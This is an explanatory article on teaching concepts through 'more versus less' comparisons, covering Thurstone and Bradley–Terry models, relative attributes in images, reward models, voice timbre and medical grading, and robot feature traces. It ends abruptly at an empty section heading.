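# Teaching concepts through "more versus less" comparisons instead of labels

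## What does it mean to teach a concept by comparison?

In machine learning, teaching by comparison means training a model on judgements about which of two examples has more of some property. The more familiar method is to label each example yes or no. Comparisons suit properties that come in degrees, such as how broadly a face smiles or how close a robot passes to a person. Psychologists used comparisons to place handwriting samples on a scale in the 1920s. Computer-vision researchers adopted the method for photographs around 2011, and developers now routinely use it to train the language models behind chatbots.

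### Labels, ratings and comparisons

An example's *degree* is the true amount of the property it has. A *label* is a yes-or-no judgement about one example on its own, such as "this face is smiling". A *rating* is a number given to one example on its own, such as 7 out of 10. A *comparison* is a judgement that one example has more of the property than another, or about as much. Usage varies, and *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) counts a thumbs-up as the simplest kind of rating, though it is a label by the definitions here.

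Labels are hard to apply in the middle of the range. *Relative Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011) shows photographs of three actors. Scarlett Johansson is smiling, Jared Leto isn't, and Hugh Laurie is somewhere in between. People who have to answer yes or no will probably disagree about whether Laurie is smiling, but they can all agree that he is smiling less than Johansson and more than Leto. Parikh and Grauman expected ratings to have the same problem as labels, since it is harder to agree on how strongly someone smiles than on who smiles more. Experiments can test whether people really compare more reliably than they rate.

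### Five clips of a robot arm

Suppose a camera records five clips of a robot arm passing a person. The property is closeness, so the clip with the smallest distance between arm and person has the most of it. The teacher has a limit of 30 cm in mind.

| Clip | Nearest distance to the person | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 cm | acceptable |
| B | 60 cm | acceptable |
| C | 40 cm | acceptable |
| D | 20 cm | too close |
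| E | 5 cm | too close |

A learner that sees only the labels can work out that D and E are each closer than A, B and C, which settles six of the ten possible pairs. It can't tell which is closer in the other four: A and B, A and C, B and C, and D and E. The difference between D and E matters most, because 20 cm may be an uncomfortable pass and 5 cm is nearly a collision.

Now suppose the teacher compares all ten pairs and gives no labels. The learner then knows the complete order of the clips. (Four comparisons between neighbouring clips would be enough if the learner may assume that closer-than is transitive.) But it doesn't know the limit, which could fall in any of the four gaps between neighbours, or all five clips could be acceptable, or none. The comparisons give the learner no reason to prefer any of these six possibilities. The labels narrow the limit to somewhere between 20 and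 40 cm, but don't identify it as 30 cm.

Ratings could in principle convey both the order of the examples and the cutoff for the concept. A teacher who rates the clips 1, 3, 4, 7 and 10 for closeness gives their order and something about the spacing between them, and could add that anything above 5 is too close. This works only if each teacher uses the scale the same way from day to day and different teachers use it the same way as each other.

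The number of possible comparisons also grows faster than the number of clips. A hundred clips need a hundred labels or ratings, but they form 4,950 pairs. In practice, a teacher compares a small fraction of the pairs and the learner infers the rest.

### The forms a comparison can take

The simplest comparison is an ordered pair, such as "E is closer than D." Sometimes the two items look the same, so the method in *Relative Attributes* also accepts "about equal" pairs and tries to give the items in each such pair similar scores.

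People often can't tell which of two images shows more of an attribute. Yu and Grauman (2015), in *Just Noticeable Differences in Visual Attributes*, ask the reader to imagine sorting photographs of Barack Obama by how serious he looks. The extremes are easy to tell apart, but some photographs are so close that a forced choice between them is meaningless. They cite earlier work on fashion images in which judges saw no difference 40% of the time.

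Judgments of "about equal" are awkward to learn from because they aren't transitive. A viewer may see no difference between passes at 40 and 42 cm, none between 42 and 44, and so on up to 60, yet see at once that 40 is closer than 60. Such judgments may also add little. Yu and Grauman found that including equal pairs in the training data for the 2011 method had a negligible effect on its later predictions.

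A full ranking orders many examples at once, and the teacher can include ties. Parikh and Grauman ranked eight types of outdoor scene, and their lists show how much information labels can leave out. They label coast, open country, mountain and forest as natural, and tall buildings, inner city, streets and highways as not natural. Their ranking, from least to most natural, is tall buildings, then inner city and streets (tied), then highways, then the four natural scenes (tied). The labels determine which scene is more natural in 16 of the 28 possible pairs. The ranking does so for those 16 and five more, and it marks the other seven as ties.

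Rankings can also reduce the number of questions needed. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses rankings from a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, as training data for reward learning. One earlier system it tests against calls such a model twice for every pair.

An ordered sequence provides even more comparisons per statement. The teacher records one movement in which the arm steadily approaches the person, and states that closeness increases from start to finish. If the arm never moves away during the recording, fifty frames from it yield 1,225 ordered pairs from that single statement.

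Comparisons can also include the size of the difference ("much closer", "slightly closer"). *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites earlier results in which graded comparisons outperformed either-or ones. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) treats many different kinds of feedback as orderings, so that one method can learn from all of them together.

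### The learned score

A model uses judgements like these to produce a *learned score* for each example, a number that estimates how strongly the concept applies. A good score for closeness puts E highest and A lowest, and also gives a sensible number to a clip that nobody has judged.

A classifier's confidence that the arm came too close doesn't measure how close it came. A model that has learned the 30 cm labels might give both D and E a 99% chance of being too close. Both numbers are reasonable, but they don't show that the arm came four times nearer in E. Parikh and Grauman make the same distinction between the degree of an attribute and the probability that a yes-or-no classifier assigns to it.

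People who compare things are not consistent, so the learner needs some account of how scores give rise to judgements. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* supplied one in 1927. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure anything about which a judge can think "more" or "less", including things with no physical unit, like the excellence of handwriting. The impression that a specimen makes on a judge varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone defined the scale so that these impressions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around a typical value, and assumed that whichever specimen makes the stronger impression on the day wins the comparison. The share of wins then reveals how far apart the typical values lie:

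S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two specimens. The σs are the spreads of their impressions, and r is the correlation between the two impressions within one comparison. x₁₂ is the share of comparisons that specimen 1 wins, converted into standard deviations on the normal curve. In the simplest case, all the spreads are equal and r is zero, so the square root becomes √2 times the common spread. If specimen 1 then wins 76% of the time, the two scale values differ by one spread. Thurstone called such a scale "at best an artificial construct".

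Machine learning mostly uses a close relative, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They had taste tests in mind. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had reached the same model in the late 1920s while working on chess, as Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, acknowledged. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, the chance that a judge picks one example over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write d for the score of E minus the score of D. Then

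P(judge says E is closer than D) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

This is the logistic function. When two items have the same score, judgements split 50–50. When their scores differ by 1, 73% of judgements favour the higher-scoring item, and when they differ by 2, 88% do. Suppose judges watch the clips from a bad camera angle, and 73% say that D is closer than C while 88% say that E is closer than D. D then scores 1 above C and E scores 2 above D, so E scores 3 above C, and the model predicts that 95% of judges will call E closer than C. We can test the model by comparing this prediction with their actual judgements.

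In Bradley and Terry's original model, each item has a positive "worth", and its chance of winning a comparison is its own worth divided by the sum of the two items' worths. The score is the logarithm of the worth. Bradley works through a taste test with four versions of one product and 372 comparisons, in which nobody compared versions 3 and 4. Their fitted worths are about 0.23 and 0.14, which gives version 3 a 62% chance of beating version 4. The model's predictions can be checked against the pairs that people did compare. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 trials, or 80%, compared with a predicted 83%, and a formal test over all the pairs found no reason to reject the model.

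*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the arguments for choosing the Bradley–Terry formula. One argument derives it from the single assumption that odds multiply along a chain. For example, if D beats C at odds of 2.7 to 1 and E beats D at 7.4 to 1, then E should beat C at about 20 to 1. The choice between this formula and Thurstone's normal curve rarely matters in practice, because the fitted models are usually very similar.

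The bigger assumption is that there is a single score to find. In a small example from the 1952 work, which Bradley repeats, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge chose the first diet in one comparison out of ten, the second judge in seven out of ten. Pooling their answers puts that diet last, although the second judge liked it best. More generally, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that some sets of comparisons fit no Bradley–Terry scores. Training on them still produces the scores whose predictions come closest to the data. Even when the model holds exactly, only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

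### Reward models and preference tuning

A *reward model*, usually trained on comparisons, scores another model's behaviour so that the other model can learn to improve it. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compares short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns, from as few comparisons as possible, to behave in ways the person prefers. Lambert (2025) describes three steps for training language models this way in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers train a model to follow users' requests. Next, they collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model towards higher scores.

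The fitting step typically uses the Bradley–Terry model again, with a neural network computing the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes this step as logistic regression on differences in reward and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute quantity.

*Preference tuning* does without the reward model. Developers train the language model directly on pairs of responses, so that it comes to favour the chosen response over the rejected one. (Lambert uses "preference fine-tuning" more broadly, for both routes.)

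The same mathematics applies to preference as to closeness, but "Which answer is better?" doesn't name a property the way "Which clip is closer?" does. The judge has to weigh accuracy against tone, length and whatever else comes to mind, and the learned score represents that mixture.

### Comparisons and monotonic constraints

A comparison is a piece of data about two particular examples. A *monotonic constraint* is a rule that a designer builds into the model: the output may never fall when a chosen input rises. For the robot arm, the designer could feed in the measured distance and forbid the closeness score to fall as the distance shrinks. (Strictly, the chosen input is then the distance with its sign reversed.)

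The rule applies even to a pass at 50 cm, which nobody filmed, and training cannot break it. A model trained on the ten comparisons may get some of them wrong, and its behavior at 50 cm could be anything. But to use the rule, the designer needs an input that tracks the property. Distance is easy to measure, but no single pixel's value rises as a smile widens. The rule also doesn't require the model to distinguish between the clips, so a model that gives all five the same score satisfies it.

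"Monotone" has another meaning in research on preferences. In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) use it to describe how a model responds to a new comparison. If a teacher prefers *a* to *b*, the score of *a* should go up and the score of *b* should go down. Many widely used models, including large language models, don't guarantee this. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) observed that after training on a preference for one response over another, a model can become less likely to produce the preferred one.

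## How does a learner turn ordered pairs into a measure of degree?

The method in *Relative Attributes* gives every example a single number, and adjusts the formula behind that number until it agrees with the teacher's comparisons. Software first converts each photograph into a list of numbers called features. Parikh and Grauman used 512 numbers that summarise an image's texture, plus a colour histogram for faces. The learned score is a weighted sum of the features:

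r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each attribute has its own weights, so "smiling" and "young" draw on the same features in different proportions.

### From pairs to weights

The teacher supplies ordered pairs ("i has more than j") and "about equal" pairs. Ideally the scores would agree with all of them. Real judgements tend to conflict somewhere, though, and finding the weights that satisfy the greatest number of pairs is NP-hard, which makes an exact solution impractical for large sets. Parikh and Grauman therefore adapted a method that Thorsten Joachims had published in 2002 for ranking web pages from users' clicks. It lets each pair miss its target by some amount, called slack, and charges for the misses:

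minimise ½‖w‖² + C (Σ ξᵢⱼ² + Σ γᵢⱼ²)

subject to r(xᵢ) − r(xⱼ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ for every ordered pair, and |r(xᵢ) − r(xⱼ)| ≤ γᵢⱼ for every "about equal" pair.

Here ξ is the slack of an ordered pair. If it is zero, the example with more of the attribute leads by at least 1. If it is between 0 and 1, the order is right but the lead is too small, and if it is above 1, the scores reverse the teacher's order. For an equal pair, γ is the gap between the two scores. Because the penalty squares each miss, one pair that misses by 2 adds as much to it as four pairs that miss by 1. The constant C sets how heavily slack counts relative to the first term, which favours small weights. The required lead of 1 only sets the unit of the scores. If no pair needs slack, a required lead of 10 would multiply every score by ten and leave the order unchanged.

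If an item's score is a weighted sum of its features, the gap between two items' scores equals the weighted sum of the differences between their features. Each ordered pair, with item i ranked above item j, therefore reduces to one list of numbers, xᵢ − xⱼ, and the learner needs weights that give every such list a positive total. A support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, solves almost the same problem. The ranking version separates xᵢ − xⱼ from xⱼ − xᵢ.

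A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose there are only two features: x₁ measures how far the corners of the mouth turn up, and x₂ measures how bright the photograph is. Photo P has features (1, 3), Q has (2, 1) and R has (4, 2). The teacher says that Q shows more of a smile than P, and R more than Q. The difference vectors are Q − P = (1, −2) and R − Q = (2, 1). If C is so large that slack is negligible, the weights must satisfy

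w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1 and 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1

The smallest weights that do so are w₁ = 0.6 and w₂ = −0.2. P then scores 0, Q scores 1 and R scores 2. A new photo with features (3, 1) scores 1.6, which puts it between Q and R although nobody has compared it with another photo.

The negative weight on brightness is a flaw. It arises because P, the photo with the least smile, happens to be the brightest. Take a fourth photo, S, with features (2, 0), which has the same mouth as Q in a darker picture. S scores 1.2, slightly above Q. If the teacher adds that Q and S are about equal, the brightness weight has to fall to zero, and the smallest weights become w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The score is now just the mouth measurement. (With real data, as Yu and Grauman found, equal pairs matter far less.)

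### Why a classifier's confidence is not a degree

We can also train an ordinary support vector machine on the same four photos, labelling P "not smiling" and the other three "smiling". P and Q are the nearest examples on opposite sides, and they alone determine the boundary, so deleting R and S from the training set wouldn't move it. The classifier's score is 0.4x₁ − 0.8x₂ + 1, where a positive score means "smiling".

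| Photo | Mouth | Brightness | Label | Score from the two ordered pairs | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | not smiling | 0 | −1 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | smiling | 1 | 1 |
| R | 4 | 2 | smiling | 2 | 1 |
| S | 2 | 0 | smiling | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The classifier gets every label right, but it gives the broad grin in R the same score as the slight smile in Q, and it gives the highest score to the slight smile in the dark photo. The labels contain no information about the order of Q, R and S, so the classifier can rank them in any order as long as all three stay on the correct side. The ranking method relied less on brightness because its training included the comparison that placed R above Q.

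Parikh and Grauman compared learning from ordered pairs with learning from labels on real photographs. They used 2,688 outdoor scenes in eight categories, with six attributes such as "natural" and "open", and 800 photos of eight public figures, with 11 attributes such as "smiling" and "chubby". For each attribute, they trained a ranking model on ordered pairs and a classifier on labels, then used each one's scores to predict which of two held-out images had more of the attribute. The ranking model ordered 89% of the scene pairs and 82% of the face pairs correctly, compared with 80% and 67% for the classifier and 50% for guessing. Some of the gap between the two must come from the data, since the orderings contain distinctions that the labels leave out.

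The supervision was also cruder than comparing individual images. One colleague of the researchers ranked the eight people and the eight types of scene on each attribute, and the researchers applied those rankings to every image. If the colleague ranked Zac Efron above Jared Leto for smiling, every training photo of Efron counted as more smiling than every training photo of Leto. The test used the same rankings as its answer key, so the 89% and 82% measure how well the scores reproduce one person's ordering of categories.

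Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman (2015), in *WhittleSearch*, later collected judgements about individual photographs and found that the category rankings contradicted 23% of them for "smiling". In one photo, for example, Leto is clearly smiling more than Alex Rodriguez. They then trained rankers on each kind of judgement and tested them on roughly 200 pairs. Training on individual images instead of categories lowered the error rate from 39% to 33% for scenes and from 26% to 23% for shoes, but raised it from 28% to 30% for faces. People also disagreed less about individual images (6% of answers) than about categories (13%). Judging individual images takes many more questions, but the answers apply to the images themselves.

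### Placing a category that has no examples

Once each attribute has a score, a teacher can describe a category the learner has no images of. Machine-learning researchers call this zero-shot learning. Parikh and Grauman represent each known category by its images' average score on each attribute and the spread around that average. They work out an unseen category's averages from the teacher's comparisons.

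Suppose the known animals have average furriness scores of 1 for giraffes, 2 for cows, 4 for dogs and 7 for rabbits. (The numbers are invented, but the rules are Parikh and Grauman's.)

- "Bears are furrier than giraffes but less furry than rabbits" puts bears at the midpoint, 4.
- A one-sided description uses the average gap between neighbouring categories. The gaps here are 1, 2 and 3, so the average is 2, and an animal "furrier than rabbits" goes at 9.
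- If the teacher doesn't mention furriness, the new category gets the average and the spread of all the training images.

For the attributes the teacher mentions, the learner gives the new category the average spread of the known categories. It then assigns a new image to whichever category, seen or unseen, makes the image's scores most likely.

The one-sided rule is a guess about distance, based on Parikh and Grauman's reasoning that a new category is probably about as far from its neighbour as known categories are from each other. But "furrier than rabbits" is equally true of an animal with a furriness score of 7.1 and one with a score of 20, and the rule places the animal outside the range the learner has seen.

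In tests with six known categories and two unseen ones, the method classified images more accurately than an earlier zero-shot method based on yes-or-no attributes, and more accurately than a version of itself that used classifier scores. Comparing just two pairs of known categories per attribute was enough. Loose descriptions, such as comparing a person's age with that of someone much older instead of someone close in age, also did little harm. The advantage over classifier scores disappeared when only three known categories were left, and with two, ordering the categories gives the same information as labeling them.

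They also tested whether people find comparative descriptions informative. Their software described a photo on three randomly chosen attributes, either with yes-or-no statements or relative to reference images ("more chubby than this one, less chubby than that one"). Eighteen people each saw one kind of description and tried to pick out the photo it referred to from three images, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Their first choice was right 48% of the time with comparative descriptions and 34% with yes-or-no ones. The yes-or-no descriptions were therefore barely better than guessing, but even with comparative ones, people's first choice was wrong slightly more than half the time.

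### Learning the features as well

A weighted sum can only be as good as its features, and nobody designed the 2011 texture features with smiles in mind. Souri, Noury and Adeli (2015), in *Deep Relative Attributes*, replaced them with a neural network that learns its features from the pairs. The network turns each image into a score, and the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a probability p that the first image has more. Training then minimises

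loss = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

where t is 1 if the first image has more, 0 if the second does, and 0.5 if they are about equal. Suppose the first image leads by 2 points, so that p is 0.88. If the teacher agrees, the loss is 0.13. If the teacher had the order the other way round, it is 2.13. For an "about equal" pair it is 1.13, against a minimum of 0.69 when the scores are level.

Souri and colleagues explain why they used a logistic loss instead of training the gap to match a target number with a squared error. The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap widens in the right direction, though by less and less. A squared error would penalise a gap for being too large, and so would push a slight difference and an enormous one towards the same size. The logistic loss also grows roughly linearly when a pair is badly wrong, so a mistaken answer affects the model less than it would under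 a squared error.

The table shows the percentage of pairs ordered correctly, averaged over attributes. The middle row is a control that keeps the 2011 ranking method but takes its features from a network trained only to classify images.

| Method | Scenes | Faces | Shoes, clear differences | Shoes, subtle differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 ranking method, original features | 88.8 | 80.6 | 89.6 | 61.6 |
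| 2011 ranking method, network features | 94.9 | 84.3 | 90.8 | 65.9 |
| Network trained on the pairs | 97.8 | 94.5 | 95.7 | 71.3 |

Most of the improvement came from better ready-made features for scenes and from training the features on the comparisons for faces. When the differences between shoes were subtle, even the best model was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Some attributes occupy a small part of the image, and a model that processes the whole image can miss them. *Deep Relative Attributes* performed worse than a more localised method on a set of faces with attributes such as visible teeth. *End-to-End Localization and Ranking for Relative Attributes* (2016) describes a network that learns to find the relevant region as well as to score the attribute. It trains only on ordered pairs, so nobody has to mark the mouth to teach "smiling".

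Today's general-purpose image models may already contain much of what the training used to supply. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh tested seven of them in *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025), using nine datasets with attributes such as age, crowd size and head pose. In many cases the 2011 formula, a weighted sum of features, put the images in the right order when applied to these models' far better features. Often two extreme examples, one with very little of the attribute and one with a great deal, were enough to find the weights.

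### Pairs too close to order

A learned score is almost never exactly equal for two different images, so the model ranks one above the other even where people see no difference. Yu and Grauman argued in 2015 that no single threshold on the gap in score can identify these ties, because the same gap can correspond to an obvious difference between some images and an invisible one between others. Similarly, the smallest change of colour that people can detect depends on the colour they start from. Psychologists call such a change a just-noticeable difference, and define it as one that observers detect at least half the time.

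Yu and Grauman's alternative combines two pieces of evidence about a new pair of images. The first is how the gap between their scores compares with the gaps in training pairs that people could order and in those they couldn't. The second is how many of the most similar training pairs people could order. If the combined evidence favours a visible difference, the model reports which image has more of the attribute. Otherwise it reports a tie.

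Yu and Grauman measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the target pairs and raises few false alarms. On faces, the local method scored 74.0, against 63.5 for a fixed gap. On shoes, it scored 63.8 against 60.1, but the results varied enough between runs that this improvement is less certain. The fixed gap did better for "comfort", which they considered the most subjective of the four shoe attributes. They had removed pairs with unreliable annotator answers, so a raw collection of judgements would probably be harder.

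Ordinary photo collections contain few subtle pairs, so subtle differences are hard to learn from them. In *Thinking Outside the Pool*, Yu and Grauman (2019) trained a network to generate pairs of realistic images that the current ranking model gets wrong. People then label those pairs, and the ranking model trains on them. This improved accuracy on subtle comparisons even after the real labelled images had run out.

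### Searching by comparison

Shoppers who can't name the shoe they want can often still say "like this, but shinier". WhittleSearch uses such comparisons to search. If a shopper says the target is shinier than shoe X and less formal than shoe Y, the system compares every shoe's learned scores with those of X and Y and moves the shoes that fit both statements to the top. Further statements narrow the results.

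In a second version, the system asks the questions. For each attribute, it starts from the shoe with the median score, so that "more or less pointy than this one?" splits the collection in half. It estimates which attribute's question would remove the most uncertainty, asks that one, and moves to the median of the remaining half. Kovashka and colleagues used simulated answers to measure how many questions it took to bring a target image into the top 40 results. Their method needed 12 questions for shoes, 10 for scenes and 4 for faces, compared with 21, 21 and 9 when the system asked about a random attribute of the current best match.

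The system treats each answer as evidence that makes some images more probable and others less so, and it never discards an image. Kovashka and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of deleting every image on the wrong side of each answer, but this deleted the correct image in about 93% of searches. Each error in the learned scores may be small, but a search that treats a dozen scores as exact will almost certainly go wrong somewhere.

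### Voices and disease severity

Recent work applies the same idea to qualities that are harder to define than a smile, such as voice timbre, which makes two voices sound different at the same pitch and loudness. In *The First Voice Timbre Attribute Detection Challenge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) asked teams to decide which of two recordings is brighter, hoarser or more "magnetic", using 18 such descriptors. The data cover 101 speakers and 6,038 ordered pairs of speakers. As in 2011, the annotation applies to a category, here the speaker, and carries over to every recording of that speaker. That is probably safer for timbre than for smiling, since a voice changes less between recordings than a facial expression does between images.

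The challenge's baseline system takes in two recordings and outputs the probability that the second is stronger on each descriptor, without scoring either voice on its own. *QvTAD* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same design. This design allows the model to rate B brighter than A, C brighter than B, and A brighter than C, which would be impossible if each voice had one score. Wu and colleagues do use transitivity to extend their training data. If annotators placed B above A and C above B, they add a pair with C above A, subject to checks. Leaving out these extra pairs lowered accuracy on unfamiliar speakers by 1.4 percentage points.

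Wu and colleagues' full system ordered 87.0% of pairs correctly for speakers absent from the training data, against 76.0% for the baseline when they ran it themselves. But the baseline's originally reported figure was 90.7%, and Chiu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Timbre Attribute Detection with Compact and Interpretable Training-Free Acoustic Parameters*, obtained 79.3% using the same speech encoder. Because these baseline results differ so much, it is hard to say how much Wu and colleagues improved on it. Chiu and colleagues' own finding is easier to interpret because they ran all the systems they compared. They trained a small network to compare recordings using 26 standard acoustic measurements, including pitch, loudness and how much each varies. It reached 82.9%, almost the same as the 83.1% they got from a speech model with over 300 million parameters.

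*Emo-LiPO* (2026) notes that early systems for controlling the strength of emotion in synthetic speech also learned that strength from relative rankings.

In medicine, the usual aim is a grade such as "mild" or "severe", and a ranking loss doesn't supply one. As Sahu, Hayashi and Nagahara (2026) point out in *DOSE*, it doesn't supply distances either, because pairing a mild case with a moderate one imposes the same constraint as pairing it with a severe one. They estimate the distances from the whole network of comparisons. An image ranks high if it was judged more severe than many others, particularly others that were often judged more severe themselves. Training pushes two images further apart the more their ranks differ. To recover grades, they cut the finished scale into the required number of segments, choosing cuts that keep the scores within each segment close together and avoid separating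 images judged "comparable".

The results come close to a model trained on every grade. Accuracy was 74.8% against that model's 78.6% for acne, 84.5% against 86.6% for diabetic eye disease, and 78.1% against 78.0% for ulcerative colitis. These are the best results from several amounts of data, all large. Even 5% of the pairs among 1,000 images is about 25,000 comparisons, whereas grading the images would take 1,000 judgements. With 5% of the pairs, accuracy for colitis fell to 56.4%.

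Sahu and colleagues generated these comparisons from the existing grades instead of having clinicians make them, so the answers never conflict, as they acknowledge. This also helps the grading step, because "comparable" here means "has the same grade", and every tie therefore gives information about where the official boundaries lie. A doctor who calls two images comparable means that they look about equally severe, and two such images can easily fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

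## Can a person teach a robot a single concept this way?

A person can teach a robot a concept with a handful of arm movements, because each steady movement supplies many ordered pairs. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues built a teaching method on this in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), and the same four researchers extended it in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022).

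Their running example is a robot that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. The owner pushes the arm aside, but no concept the robot already has explains the push. The robot can detect this: if a much smaller push would have produced the same change in everything it knows about, the owner probably had something else in mind. It then asks for *feature traces*. The owner places the arm directly above the laptop, where the property is strongest, and moves it away until the property is absent. Every earlier position counts as "more over the laptop" than every later one. (Roboticists call the concept itself a feature, whereas the features in the 2011 image work were the numbers describing a photograph.)

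If trace i runs from state s₀ to state sₙ, with n = nᵢ, it contains nᵢ + 1 states. N traces then yield

Σ nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)/2 + N(N − 1) pairs.

The sum counts the ordered pairs within each trace. The other term counts "about equal" pairs between traces, because the method treats all starting states as equal to one another, and likewise all end states. An average trace in the 2022 paper had 31 states, and so 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces yield 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 equal ones. But if the teacher's hand drifts back for a moment, several pairs end up in the wrong order at once.

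### Anchoring both ends

A small neural network gives each state s a score φ(s), and the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into P(s ≻ s′), the chance that s has more of the property than s′. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

order loss = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′), over the ordered pairs

equal-ends loss = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)], over the equal pairs

total = order loss + λ × equal-ends loss

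Apart from the weighting, these are the losses that *Deep Relative Attributes* used for ordered and "about equal" photographs.

The method needs both the order loss and the equal-ends loss. Suppose the teacher gives two traces. One starts 10 cm above the laptop and the other 50 cm above it, and both move 30 cm to the side. Scores of 3, 2, 1, 0 along the low trace and 13, 12, 11, 10 along the high one satisfy every ordered pair. But they rate a cup well clear of the laptop (10) as more "over the laptop" than a cup just above the keyboard (3). No ordered pair connects the two traces, so the order loss can't correct this. The equal-ends loss corrects it by pulling the starting scores (3 and 13) together and the ending scores (0 and 10) together. The software then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.

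Ten traces produce about fifty ordered pairs for every equal pair. Bobu and colleagues found that training could settle on scores that didn't match at the ends of the traces, so they copied each equal pair five times and set λ to 10. This gives the 90 equal pairs roughly the weight of 4,500 pairs.

The shared ends anchor the scale, which order alone can't do. For the laptop, the teacher stops once the arm is as far away as they want it, which records a distance of 30 cm. This isn't quite a safety limit, because a score of zero marks the point where the teacher stops caring, and the robot still has to weigh any higher score against its other aims. The teacher doesn't specify the values in between, so a score of 0.5 doesn't have to mean 15 cm.

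Some concepts don't allow a clean path from the highest value to the lowest. For these, the teacher can say that a trace starts or ends at, for example, 30% of the full range. Training then shifts the scores at that end by the stated amount before comparing them with the ends of other traces. This is a rating, so it brings back some of the difficulty of giving consistent numbers, but only for two states per trace.

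### Six concepts on a seven-joint arm

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, using six concepts that they had also written as formulas. An expert who knew how the algorithm worked gave the traces.

| Concept | Where the score should be highest | Traces recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Table | High above the table | 20 |
| Coffee | Cup upside down | 20 |
| Laptop | Over the laptop, falling to zero 30 cm away | 20 |
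| Moved laptop | The same, with the laptop in a new place at test time | 40 |
| Closeness to a person | Near the person, in a zone that reaches further in front than to the side | 20 |
| Between objects | Over either of two objects, and somewhat lower between them | 40 |

They trained on random subsets of these traces and compared the learned scores with the formula at 10,000 states drawn evenly from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for "table" and "laptop", but other concepts, such as "between objects", needed more. With ten traces, maps of the learned scores closely resembled the true ones for most concepts. The statistical tests are less informative because they mainly show that the trained networks beat untrained ones.

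The exception was "between objects," for which the network learned the general shape from ten traces but missed the finer structure. Its input was the 27 coordinates of every joint and object, many of which were correlated because the joints of an arm move together. When the researchers gave it only the nine coordinates that matter (those of the tip of the arm and the two objects), it learned the finer structure too.

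The same problem appeared when Bobu and colleagues added nine numbers for the orientation of the arm's tip. Errors rose for all six concepts, most of all for "closeness to a person" and "moved laptop". The main results therefore come from networks given only positions or only orientations, whichever suited the concept. The team also tried automating this choice by training a network on each kind of input with half the traces and keeping the one that better predicted the other half. This method chose correctly about 85% of the time, and learning got worse when it chose wrongly. So a few traces are enough to teach a concept if someone has already narrowed down what it could depend on.

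Twelve people who didn't know the method then taught "table", "laptop" and "closeness to a person", with ten traces each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating. Their errors were much closer to the experts' than to an untrained network's. The difference from the experts wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.096), though a study of twelve people could easily miss a real difference. All twelve had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which concepts to teach. Bobu and colleagues expect people to have more trouble with abstract concepts such as comfort, or with concepts that change abruptly, such as hard constraints.

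### One concept at a time, or the whole task at once

The usual alternative is for a person to demonstrate the whole task and for the robot to infer a reward, a score for how good a behaviour is overall. But a demonstration has many possible explanations. A person who steers a cup around a laptop may be protecting the laptop or may just like curved paths. Demonstrations also stay mostly in good states, whereas a person giving a trace deliberately includes bad ones.

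In one set of experiments, the robot already knew two concepts and lacked a third. Traces plus a corrective push produced a more accurate reward than demonstrations for each of the three missing concepts tested and at every amount of data. This was true even though each demonstration contained about twice as many states. The advantage held even when novices taught the missing concept in the simulator and an expert gave the demonstrations on the real arm.

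Results were more mixed when the robot started with no concepts. If the reward depended only on height above the table, demonstrations eventually worked well too. With two or three concepts, 30 expert traces and three demonstrations beat 30 demonstrations. But when the robot combined several concepts taught by novices, traces had no reliable advantage. The setting also favoured traces, because the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the concepts the teacher taught, which is the form the method assumes.

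Comparisons can also help with the weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has a list of concepts and some demonstrations from a person. The robot works out which concepts the person neglected while demonstrating, asks them to choose between two movements that differ in those concepts, and tells them what to look at. In simulation, this way of choosing questions beat the standard one by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, choosing questions this way and telling people what to look at each improved the result.

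### What moving the arm can't show

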